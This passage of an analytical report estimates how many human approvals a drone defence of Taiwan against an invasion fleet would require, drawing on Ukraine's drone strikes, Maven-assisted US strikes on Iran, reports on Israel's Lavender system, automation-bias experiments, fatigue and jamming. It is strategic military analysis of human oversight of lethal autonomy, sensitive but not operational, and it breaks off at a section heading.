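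|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | – | 4,000 | 100 |
| Number of ships | 100 to 1,000 | 1,333 to 13,333 | 33 to 333 |
| Drones per ship | 15 to 156 | 1,500 to 15,600 | 100 |
| Speed of the fleet | 10 to 20 knots | 2,800 to 5,500 | 70 to 136 |
| Time over which the fleet arrives | 24 hours to all at once | 440 to 4,000 | 11 to 100 |

If each ship stays within reach for three hours, as assumed here, a fleet that took 24 hours to arrive would give the defenders 27 hours in all. None of these inputs changes the required rate by more than about a factor of ten, but changing what one approval covers can change it by a factor of 12,000, from 4,000 approvals an hour to one every three hours.

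Approving attacks ship by ship would require 100 decisions an hour, whether each ship takes 15 drones or 156. Supply officers would still need to know the number of drones per ship, which is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

If several of the other inputs change together, they can affect the number of approvals more than the choice between approving each drone and approving each ship. If 100 ships arrived over 24 hours and each took 15 drones, approving every drone would mean only about 56 approvals an hour. If 1,000 ships arrived together at 20 knots, approving one ship at a time would mean about 455 an hour.

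At the other extreme, 1,000 fast ships that each took 156 drones would require about 71,000 drone approvals an hour. Taiwan would need 156,000 long-range drones, far more than it is likely to have.

Launching in bursts would raise the peak rate. If Chinese aircraft kept the launch teams under cover for all but 30 minutes of the three hours (an assumption), the teams would have to launch attacks on 300 ships in that half hour, a rate of 600 an hour. A commander could approve the attacks more slowly, starting when the fleet left port, about six hours before it arrived, and continuing while the teams hid. Spread over six hours, 300 approvals, one per ship, would average 50 an hour, though the early ones would be based on older information.

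### How these rates compare with published figures

There appears to be no widely cited estimate of how many decisions an hour a war over Taiwan would require. The closest published figure is a U.S. Army goal reported by Probasco. Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, choosing and dismissing targets with the help of software called Maven Smart System. The goal applies to armies in general, and Probasco does not connect it to Taiwan.

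The army's figure includes targets that soldiers dismiss, so it should be compared with the number of contacts. A fleet of 1,000 ships, plus two decoys or bystanders for each, would produce 3,000 contacts in three hours, or 1,000 an hour. This happens to match the army's figure, which suggests that sorting the contacts in the largest case would be about as demanding as the American army leaders' goal. Approving every drone in the middle case would take four times as many decisions.

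The online summary of *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET study, cites "US Strikes 5,500 Targets in Iran," an update from Admiral Brad Cooper on Operation Epic Fury, an American air campaign in 2026. Commanders would take 55 hours to approve attacks on that many targets at 100 approvals an hour, and less than an hour and a half at 4,000 an hour.

An air campaign can spread its decisions over a longer period than a defence of the strait can. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an American planning process that takes 72 hours to prepare a day's air sorties. A planner can choose a building three days before the attack and expect it to be in the same place. A ship in the strait is within reach for three hours, so defenders have to compile the target list during the attack.

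In the CSIS wargames, China's surface fleet frequently lost about 150 ships, according to War on the Rocks' *Hedging with Humility*. Spread evenly over four weeks, that is one ship every four and a half hours. Even if 40 drones were used against each ship and commanders approved every drone separately, they would average only about nine approvals an hour over the campaign. The argument that there would be too many attacks for people to approve each one therefore depends on the peak rate.

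A large number of drones does not always mean many attack decisions. David Ochmanek of RAND has described simulations with 1,000 uncrewed aircraft over Taiwan and the strait. The War Zone quotes him as saying that these aircraft fly in front and do the sensing while crewed aircraft hang back. A drone that only watches needs no approval to attack, but it adds contacts, which makes it more work to decide which ones are targets.

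Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that military advantage is shifting from firepower to the speed at which a force can decide and act, but she does not estimate how many decisions an hour that would take. She is referring to software that shortens the time from detection to attack. A commander can also speed up the attack by letting each approval cover more weapons, even if no single decision is made faster.

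## How fast people can approve attacks

One person who takes a minute over each decision can give 60 approvals an hour. Approving every drone in the middle case of 300 ships would take 4,000 approvals an hour, about 67 times as many. One person also could not approve attacks on 100 ships an hour, though two people could just keep up. With ten mixed raids an hour, one approver would be busy for only ten minutes of each hour.

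Whether human approval slows the defence therefore depends on how many people have the authority to approve attacks and how long each person needs to assess one properly.

### From one approver to a team

The number of approvers kept busy equals the decision rate multiplied by the time each decision takes. At 20 seconds each, 4,000 decisions an hour would take about 22 hours of work, so about 22 people would have to work without a pause. The first number in each cell of the table is the number of people needed if everyone is fully occupied, and the number in brackets includes some spare capacity.

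| What needs approval | Per hour | 20 seconds each | One minute each | Five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone | 4,000 | 22 (27) | 67 (75) | 333 (352) |
| Every ship, plus identification, damage checks and other decisions | 620 | 3.4 (6) | 10 (14) | 52 (59) |
| Every ship, release only | 100 | 0.6 (2) | 1.7 (3) | 8.3 (12) |
| Every mixed raid | 10 | 0.1 (1) | 0.2 (1) | 0.8 (2) |

The spare capacity matters because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose 100 requests an hour come in at random and decisions average one minute, some shorter and some longer. Two approvers could handle that many, but the average request would wait 2.3 minutes because requests sometimes come in clusters. A third approver would cut the wait to about 13 seconds. The numbers in brackets follow a common rule of thumb for queues, which is to add the square root of the number of fully occupied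 people. Bigger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. A team of 67 approvers needs about eight more, while a team of two needs a third person.

That rule covers ordinary unevenness but not the bursts in which this defence would launch. If Chinese aircraft kept the launch teams under cover for all but half an hour, as assumed earlier, requests for all 300 ships might arrive in those 30 minutes. Two approvers would need 150 minutes for them, so the last decision would come two hours after its request. A fleet at 15 knots would have sailed 55 km in that time. Ten approvers could keep up, which is five times the number based on the hourly average.

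Decisions at the end of a flight would come even closer together. If 50 drones from one raid each sent back a picture within the same two minutes, and each picture took 20 seconds to judge, one person would need about 17 minutes to judge them all. Eight or nine people could do it in time but would then have nothing to do until the next raid. Each decision would have to be quick, because a drone flying at 180 km/h covers a kilometre every 20 seconds.

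The numbers are smaller on a beach. A wave of 20 landing craft is in view for about eleven minutes, and a drone may need two of those minutes to reach its target. A single approver who took a minute over each craft would get through nine of the 20 in the remaining nine minutes. Three approvers would finish in seven minutes, so five beaches would need 15 people.

None of these teams is large for an army, since even 352 approvers would be about the size of two or three infantry companies. Authorising all of them to approve attacks would be harder than staffing the teams. If a single general kept that authority and took a minute for each approval, he could release 180 of the 12,000 drones in three hours, or 1.5 percent. A bigger staff wouldn't help, because a chain of approval moves only as fast as its slowest level. Even if twenty analysts prepared the cases, the general would still have to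 approve each one.

An army can therefore have people approve every drone only if it spreads authority widely. It can have them approve every ship even if it keeps authority at the top, provided the general shares the job with two or three deputies. If authority is spread among 75 approvers, they won't all judge alike, two of them may approve attacks on the same ship, and each will need training and an up-to-date picture of the fleet. Filling 75 posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 225 people, although the peak on the first crossing would last only a few hours.

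### Drone strikes in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best example of an army that makes many attack decisions at once. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, an average of 94 an hour. According to RBC-Ukraine, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put the total for May 2026 at more than 181,000 targets, or about 243 an hour, more than double the 2025 rate. The ministry announced in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) that the total for 2026 had passed 800,000 by late June.

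The average for 2025 is close to the 100 approvals an hour needed to approve attacks ship by ship in the middle case. The average for May 2026 is above the 200 an hour needed to approve salvos of 20 drones, but both averages are far below 4,000 an hour.

But these totals count only hits. The number of decisions must be higher, because the totals leave out drones that missed or lost their link. Assuming one attempt in three succeeded, Ukrainian crews were making about 730 attempts an hour in May. The totals may also be inflated, because units earn points for each confirmed strike and exchange them for drones and other equipment, which gives them a motive to claim as many as they can. The requirement for video limits overclaiming but doesn't rule it out.

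Pilots made the 2025 strikes with first-person-view and bomber drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). A pilot steering a drone into a truck can see the truck and decides to hit it, so approving the attack takes almost no extra time. A commander may also have given permission beforehand, but the totals don't record this. Either way, the requests never form one long queue, because each crew handles its own.

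This carries over well to the last 5 km off Taiwan, where soldiers would fly similar drones at landing craft they can see. Hanacek and Richards argue in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that the geography even favours Taiwan, because it could launch drones from hidden positions at targets in the open. Ukraine's totals are a poor guide to the outer layer. The ministry lists soldiers, vehicles and other drones as targets, and the pilots worked along a whole front all year. Off Taiwan, the long-range drones would steer themselves while searching for moving ships, and most of the decisions would fall within three hours.

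### The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

The rate that American army leaders hope to reach with Maven Smart System is about four times Ukraine's average for May 2026. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps had used about 20 people in exercises to match the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. C4ISRNET reported the goal in 2024 as helping "a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". If that means one commander, each decision would get 3.6 seconds. The longer time is more likely because Probasco assigns the decisions to firing units, in the plural. Only the longer time would let anyone look at the evidence.

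C4ISRNET also quoted one of the corps's generals as saying that soldiers could now complete a "target pass" in under a minute. That seems to be the time it takes to hand a target on to the next step, so we can't infer from it how long anyone spends judging the target. Much of Maven's advantage similarly comes from removing delays before and after the decision. The software marks possible targets in satellite images, carries requests up the chain of command and stores the damage assessment afterwards. People can therefore decide sooner without spending less time judging each target.

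### American strikes on Iran

The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Later totals come from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* and from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, quoted in WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*.

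| Period | Who | Targets struck | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | United States | over 1,000 | 42 |
| First 12 days | United States | over 5,500 | 19 |
| After day 10 | United States | 300 to 500 a day | 13 to 21 |
| First 14 days | United States and Israel | over 15,000 | 45 |

The first day of the Iran campaign met the benchmark Admiral Aquilino set for the Pacific in 2023, which was 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the opening days hit more targets per day than any American or Israeli campaign in recent decades. But 42 an hour is less than half the rate needed to approve attacks ship by ship in the middle case, and about a hundredth of the rate needed to approve every drone.

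The record pace is also a poor measure of how fast people approved the strikes, because planners had prepared the first target list in advance, an advantage that defenders of the strait would lack. CSIS says the pace later dropped because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the original list was probably running out. It doesn't list a shortage of people to give the final approval as a reason. New targets take time because somebody has to identify each one, check the identification and plan the attack.

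The 5,500 targets included more than 60 ships, or about one every five hours, which is too low a rate to test how fast people can approve attacks. The figure doesn't separate ships at sea from ships in port.

Cooper wrote on 11 March, in a statement that CSET reprints, that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. That could be true however long each decision took and however many targets it covered. Strike waves hit Iran nearly every hour on 10 March. Commanders may have approved each wave as a whole, which would mean about one approval an hour for 20 targets or more, or they may have approved each target separately, which would mean at least 20 times as many approvals.

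One strike hit a school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error in wartime and thought the new technology was an unlikely cause. An approver who worked only from those maps would have had no reason to refuse the strike, whether the decision took 20 seconds or five minutes.

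### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known report of very fast approvals in war is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine of Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence used during the war in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In an extract printed by Longreads (2024), an intelligence officer describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male. He thought the human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". Abraham relied on six intelligence officers, according to Utrecht University. Fortune (2024) adds that the list reportedly held up to 37,000 people at one point and that the officers believed the software was right about 90 percent of the time. The officers are unnamed, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

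The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and did not contain a list of confirmed militants to attack, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports. Its analysts are ordered to verify each target independently, according to a statement quoted in The Washington Times (2024). In an account of its data tools, the IDF writes that operational commanders, not analysts or software, approve strikes, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of each one.

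Outside researchers also disagree. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* takes seriously the reports of checks lasting under a minute, and suggests trust in the software, pressure to approve many targets, and tired analysts as likely causes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty the commanders had decided to accept.

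The two accounts may partly describe different steps, since an analyst could spend 20 seconds on a name and a commander could assess the strike later. But they still conflict, because the officer in Abraham's article connects his 20 seconds directly to authorising a bombing.

If the 20-second checks did happen, the number of targets didn't make them necessary. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours of work. At five minutes each, it takes about 3,100 hours, or 31 hours for each of 100 analysts. An army at war for months could have found that time. A defender of Taiwan would have far less, because the ships would be within reach for hours and most would have to be stopped on the first crossings. The lesson that still applies to Taiwan is that approvals can become hurried because an organisation wants more of them, even when it has time to check carefully.

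### What a fast approval is worth

An approver who sees a machine's recommendation may go along with it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's correct advice. In the strait, these mistakes could lead an approver to approve an attack on a trawler or reject one on a troop carrier.

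People do follow bad advice about whom to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which a total of 558 people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulated drone mission. Participants made a choice, heard a robot's advice, which was random, and could then change their minds. First choices were right about 70 percent of the time and final choices about 50 percent, according to UC Merced, Holbrook's university. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians harmed by drone strikes before the task, and interviews suggested that people took it seriously.

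Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from an algorithm. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave a similar task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with some university education who had done it in 2022. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which might be wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials where the algorithm was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and experience with AI, they estimated 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

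The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups failed to switch to the right answer in about 45 percent of trials, although Kahn and colleagues caution that some people may have been confident in their first answer. The comparison can't show that military training caused the difference. Cadets are a selected group, they had scored 77 percent in practice rounds against the public's 52 percent, and the two surveys were three years apart, with public exposure to AI in between.

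*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) isolates the effect of hurry, which neither experiment above does. In it, 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

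| Viewing time | Final accuracy with the system's help | Answers changed after seeing its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People relied on the system more when they had less time, which helped because it was usually right. When it was wrong, it misled many people who had first given the right answer. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 percent with two seconds of viewing and by 31 percent with ten. The difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, similarly found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did make its effects worse.

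In Hua and colleagues' study, the system alone would have scored higher than the people it was helping, who overruled good advice too often and bad advice too rarely. Of the study's results, this one most weakens the case for relying on human approval. Giving people five times as long to look improved their final accuracy by only about two percentage points. Human approval might still help in the strait if the system did much worse there than in testing, which is possible when the enemy is building decoys to fool it. The person would have to notice that the system was doing worse.

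More time to think doesn't solve this by itself, and explanations can mislead people. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested people supervising a group of small drones. Online volunteers read 62.5 percent of the mission correctly when the drones had decided correctly, but only 23 percent when the drones had made a mistake. Explanations from the drones made people more likely to accept a wrong decision, and five of the experts also accepted one.

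These were laboratory tasks, and none of the participants was under fire or knew the waters they were watching. In the experiments on faces, aircraft and drone targets, participants also had to answer before seeing the advice, a protection that a real approver might lack. An approver whose screen opens with a ship already marked as hostile never forms a first opinion, and that alone could make error rates higher in a headquarters.

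### When approval becomes a formality

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes requiring a person to approve each action as the strongest form of control and the slowest, and says that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Comparing how often the approver refuses attacks that are wrong with how often they refuse attacks that are right helps to show when this has happened. If the two rates are the same, the approval has become a formality, because the approver is doing no better than someone who refuses the same share of attacks at random.

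Suppose staff propose 300 attacks and 30 of them are aimed at the wrong vessels. All the percentages here are assumed.

| Approver | Refuses wrong attacks | Refuses right attacks | Wrong attacks stopped, of 30 | Right attacks lost, of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 24 | about 14 |
| Hurried | 30% | 5% | 9 | about 14 |
| Formality | 5% | 5% | 1 or 2 | about 14 |

All three approvers refuse the same number of good attacks, so the third hinders the defence as much as the first and protects almost nobody. An approver who never refuses anything is also a formality by this definition. But a low refusal rate alone doesn't prove that an approver is a formality, since the proposals might all be good. An army can test this by slipping proposals it knows to be wrong into an exercise and counting how many the approver accepts.

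Each check takes a minimum amount of time. If it takes ten seconds to study a picture and 20 to compare the ship's position with a list of neutral vessels (both assumed), anyone who approves an attack in less than 30 seconds has skipped part of the check. What the check covers also matters. If the account of Lavender is accurate and one name in ten was wrong, as many as 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would have caught only the women and girls among them.

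Extra time doesn't help an approver who has no more information to examine. A commander who knows only roughly where the fleet is could consider a raid in the outer layer for an hour and be no better able to tell which drone will find a trawler. The commander can still make a real judgement about whether to use the drones now and whether bystanders are nearby, but the approval is a formality for any single ship.

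### The case for prepared approvers

People can approve an attack quickly because most of the thinking is done beforehand. The hundred or so large ferries and amphibious ships that matter most are already known, so an approver could study them for months before a war. The approver might then need only a few seconds to recognise one in a clear picture. Commanders can also decide in advance what counts as a target, how close bystanders may be, and which cases to refer to a more senior officer.

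Research on automation bias gives this argument some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on people working with AI advice and found automation bias in nine and none in four. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own field. When experts doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) notes that emergency doctors and nurses also routinely make high-risk decisions under time pressure, though they remain open to the same biases.

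Some of the best-known protections take time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people judge a case before seeing the machine's answer and give a reason whether they agree or refuse, and that somebody checks a sample of the agreements. An earlier experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that, under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first were faster and about equally accurate. A headquarters might reasonably ask people to judge ferries and trawlers before seeing the machine's answer, because a mistake could kill hundreds of civilians, but show them the answer immediately for a warship with its radar on.

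Trained people can still fail badly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Preparation also helps less in unfamiliar situations. A militia boat posing as a fishing boat is meant to look like something the approver has learned to spare, and thousands of small boats would not have shapes the approver recognises.

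The approvers would be exhausted as well. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, kept 36 trained American service members awake for about 24 hours while they searched sonar images for objects on the seabed. Software marked possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each mark. They found targets about as well as before, but their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy. A tired approver might therefore keep working at the same pace but stop asking for a second opinion in the cases that need one.

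Having enough approvers is the simplest protection against this, at least if they approve attacks ship by ship. The defence would need 12 approvers, including spare capacity, to spend five minutes on each of 100 ships an hour. Another eight could spend a minute on each of the 300 contacts an hour that a person has to identify. Three shifts would need 60 trained people in total. Spending five minutes on every drone instead would take 352 approvers per shift, most of them looking at the same few ships.

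## Whether an approval can reach the weapon

Trained approvers can control attacks only if information reaches them and their answers reach the weapons. Jamming off Taiwan might block both. This risk gives commanders a second reason, besides the number of decisions, to let weapons attack without individual approval.

If a Taiwanese drone sent to attack a ship loses contact after launch, the officer in charge can't see which ship it finds or call off the attack, even if it is the only drone the officer has to supervise. A better link, a shorter flight or a stationary target would help, but more approvers wouldn't. Even a perfect link, however, wouldn't give an officer time to review 4,000 requests an hour.

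### What changes during the flight

As calculated earlier, a ship at 15 knots sails about 12 km while a long-range drone flies 80 km. The table makes the same comparison for other weapons. It assumes the long-range drone flies at 185 km/h (100 knots), because Pettyjohn and Campbell give no cruising speed for it. At that speed, the ship always covers 15 percent of the drone's distance.

| Weapon | Distance | Speed | Time to arrive | Ship moves |
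|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boat from the east coast | 200 km | 30 knots (assumed) | 3.6 hours | 100 km |
| Long-range drone, indirect route | 200 km | 185 km/h (assumed) | 65 minutes | 30 km |
| Long-range drone, direct route | 80 km | 185 km/h (assumed) | 26 minutes | 12 km |
| Cruise missile | 80 km | 850 km/h (assumed) | 6 minutes | 2.6 km |
| First-person-view drone | 5 km | 150 km/h | 2 minutes | 0.9 km |
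| Hellfire missile | 5 km | 1,620 km/h | 11 seconds | 90 m |

If the ship held its course and speed, a commander could send the drone to where the ship would be. But a ship that turns by 10 degrees just after the drone launches ends up 2 km from that spot. If we assume the fleet sails with 1 km between ships, about a dozen ships are within 2 km of that spot, and the drone could hit any of them.

Without a link, the person at launch can approve an area and a class of ship, but not a particular moving ship. The class can be no narrower than the weapon's sensor can recognise. The radar that Pettyjohn and Campbell propose for the long-range drones would lock on to any ship, so in practice the person would be approving an attack on any ship in the area.

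Targets that stay still are an exception. A landing barge standing on the seabed will be in the same place 26 minutes later, and an amphibious ship that has stopped to launch its landing craft may be. An officer could approve an attack on either vessel by its position, and the drone would need no link after launch, provided it can navigate accurately while China jams satellite signals.

### Two views of the link

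Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that picking out the most valuable ships from a distance would require live tracking and long-range communications, and that Taiwan should not count on having either. Their concept accepts that many weapons will be used on less important ships as a result. They base this advice on a scenario in which Taiwan fights alone after the opening bombardment, not on tests of particular radios.

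David Ochmanek of RAND was more optimistic in 2022. The 1,000 drones in his simulations formed a mesh, a network in which each drone passes data to neighbours no more than 10 km away. RAND examined eight classes of radio against jammers at various strengths and distances. According to The War Zone, it concluded that even very intensive jamming could not cut the links between neighbours if they used 5G frequencies. The drones would process most of their data on board, so a tenth of a megabyte per second would be more than enough.

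Distance explains much of the disagreement, because jamming can block a long radio link without blocking a short one. A radio signal weakens with roughly the square of the distance it travels. With equal transmitters and antennas, a drone receives a signal from another drone 10 km away 100 times as strongly as one from a jammer 100 km away. But if the drone takes its orders directly from a shore station 80 km away, and a Chinese ship is jamming from 10 km away, the jammer's signal is 64 times as strong as the station's.

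A mesh replaces the long link with several short ones. Crossing 80 km takes eight hops of 10 km. Assuming each hop works 95 percent of the time, a single chain of eight works only 66 percent of the time, but at least one of three separate chains works 96 percent of the time. These figures treat failures as independent, which is optimistic because one jammer or one warship's missiles could break several neighbouring links at once.

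The mesh would need about 610 drones to cover the full width of the strait along 360 km of coast, with one drone every 10 km in each direction. A force of 1,000 could lose nearly 400 and still keep that spacing if the survivors spread out evenly.

Ochmanek assumed a force that Taiwan wouldn't have on its own, in which drones fly at high subsonic speed and scout for American F-35 and F-22 fighters. But Lieutenant General Clint Hinote of the U.S. Air Force has argued that a drone launched from Taiwan could be small and inexpensive, because it needs only one or two sensors and a radio and doesn't have to fly far.

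Ochmanek also did not offer the mesh as a way to deliver human approvals. When a sceptical wargame official asked who would control hundreds of drones, he compared the task to directing 10,000 Uber drivers in Manhattan, which software does. In his account, the mesh's software would recognise a ship, nominate it as a target and assign arriving weapons to it. The comparison works well for coordinating the drones but poorly for authorising an attack, because a passenger requests each Uber ride, whereas the mesh's software would nominate the targets itself.

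But a mesh that worked as RAND expects could carry approvals too. Assuming a usable picture of a ship takes up 50 kilobytes, a link of 0.1 megabytes per second could carry 120 pictures a minute. The raid considered earlier would produce 25 a minute, and the people judging them would fall behind long before the link reached its limit.

### What jamming has done in Ukraine

Jamming has made ordinary radio control much less dependable in Ukraine. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* reports that drones became less effective there in late summer 2024, when electronic warfare, false satellite-navigation signals and other defences improved. Some Ukrainian units went back to controlling drones by wire. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard now trail a fibre-optic cable, up from about 20 percent. Forces would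 be unlikely to put cables on most of their drones if they could rely on radio.

Long-range links have also survived. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone that a pilot can fly by satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put cameras and mesh networks in the long-range drones it sends against Kyiv. These mesh networks are the closest combat parallel to RAND's idea. They weaken the argument that long-range drones have to fly without a link to an operator, but they don't show that a mesh would survive above a Chinese fleet with its own jammers and air defences.

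An operator using a satellite link may lose the picture just as the drone starts its final dive, the worst moment for someone who has to approve the attack. The Hornet, another Ukrainian strike drone, connects to its operator through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Steep dives and sharp turns can point the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection, according to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian report on a Business Insider interview. Taiwan might not be able to use satellites at all, since Ochmanek expects China to attack or jam them, as do Pettyjohn and Campbell.

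Taiwan would be wise to buy weapons that can work without a link, as Pettyjohn and Campbell advise, but those weapons can still carry a radio. If a drone stays in contact for part of its flight, a person may be able to steer it away from a trawler, though nobody can count on that.

Because the link is unreliable, Taiwan must decide before launch whether a drone that finds a ship but can't get an answer should turn away or attack. If it turns away, China can defeat it by jamming. Assuming the link holds on 60 percent of final approaches, Taiwan would then need about 67 drones per ship instead of 40. If the drone attacks anyway, the officer can only veto the attack, and only while the link is working.

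### Drones that finish attacks alone

Radar-guided antiship missiles such as the Styx and the Exocet have long selected ships without a link to an operator. Near the end of its flight, the missile searches for a radar echo and homes in on it, whether or not the echo comes from the ship the crew fired at. Cheap drones with cameras can now do something similar on land, though the strength of the evidence for this depends on how much of the decision the drone makes.

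The best-supported case is pixel lock and similar software, which finishes an attack on a target a person has already picked. Many Ukrainian drones have it, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. He told Business Insider that all the systems on the battlefield still depend heavily on people. Soldiers use the feature routinely, so there is little reason to doubt it exists, but the interview includes no success rate.

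Ukraine said its drones hit 41 aircraft in its June 2025 operation against Russian air bases. It also said that when some drones lost their signal, they used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. These are Ukraine's own claims, and the aircraft were parked.

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own aim point is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three people near a petrol station there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. People launched the drone towards the petrol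 station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks then selected the point to hit. The drone clipped an apartment building on the way and exploded beside people sheltering below.

The drone's computer had no encryption, so Ukrainian investigators could read its navigation maps and the code that listed the kinds of object it should attack. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that photographs of recovered drones showed one of its small computers. Ukrainian officers said that none of the half-dozen drones in the group gave off radio signals.

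Each piece of evidence has limits. Nvidia's confirmation identifies the computer but doesn't show what the computer did. Radio silence is consistent with a drone selecting its own target, but also with one flying to a fixed position. The code is the strongest evidence because it shows what the drone could do, but the conclusion that it did so on this flight comes from Ukrainian investigators and officers, whose country is a party to the war. The case is convincing overall, but an outside examination of the computer would strengthen it.

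In the strike reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), a person chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there, so the label "fully autonomous" needs some care. In the outer layer off Taiwan, the software would have to choose among moving ships spread over many kilometres, which would leave more of the decision to the weapon.

The evidence is weaker for drones that have more freedom to find and attack targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had lately tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. He was in a position to know, but Tom's Hardware doesn't give the number of attacks or cite a recovered computer as evidence. His claim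 is consistent with Zhluktenko's account if these were tests or rare exceptions. Russia has used another drone, the V2U, in combat since February 2025 and has spent months on trials in which the drone picks its own targets.

Experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* disagree about how often AI chooses the targets. One sees signs of it in nearly every video of Ukrainian long-range strikes on Russian supplies. Such videos are weak evidence, because a viewer can't tell whether a person marked the target first. Another expert expects human operators to stay involved for years. He thinks an operator could guide a drone to the right area before it searches alone, but warns that an error during an unsupervised flight of 200 km could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

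A pilot can stay in contact with a drone and still leave the search for targets to its software. In *Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian battlefield AI, Мартищенко quotes a speaker who says the software can detect a target from a kilometre away and draw a box around it before the pilot has noticed anything. The pilot is then approving a target that the software suggested, which creates a risk of automation bias.

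None of these cases involves a drone picking a moving ship out of a defended fleet. Pettyjohn and Campbell have doubts about cameras at sea, partly because the software has no terrain there to navigate by. The Belfer Center adds that intelligence from Chinese exercises provides too little data to train such weapons, so developers would also need artificial data. Its report, whose timeline ends in December 2024, put the fully autonomous weapons envisaged for Taiwan's defence at least five years away. Russia's strike on Zaporizhzhia shows that a cheap drone can do part of the job sooner than that, but not that it could do so 80 km out at sea.

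### Where a person can approve each attack

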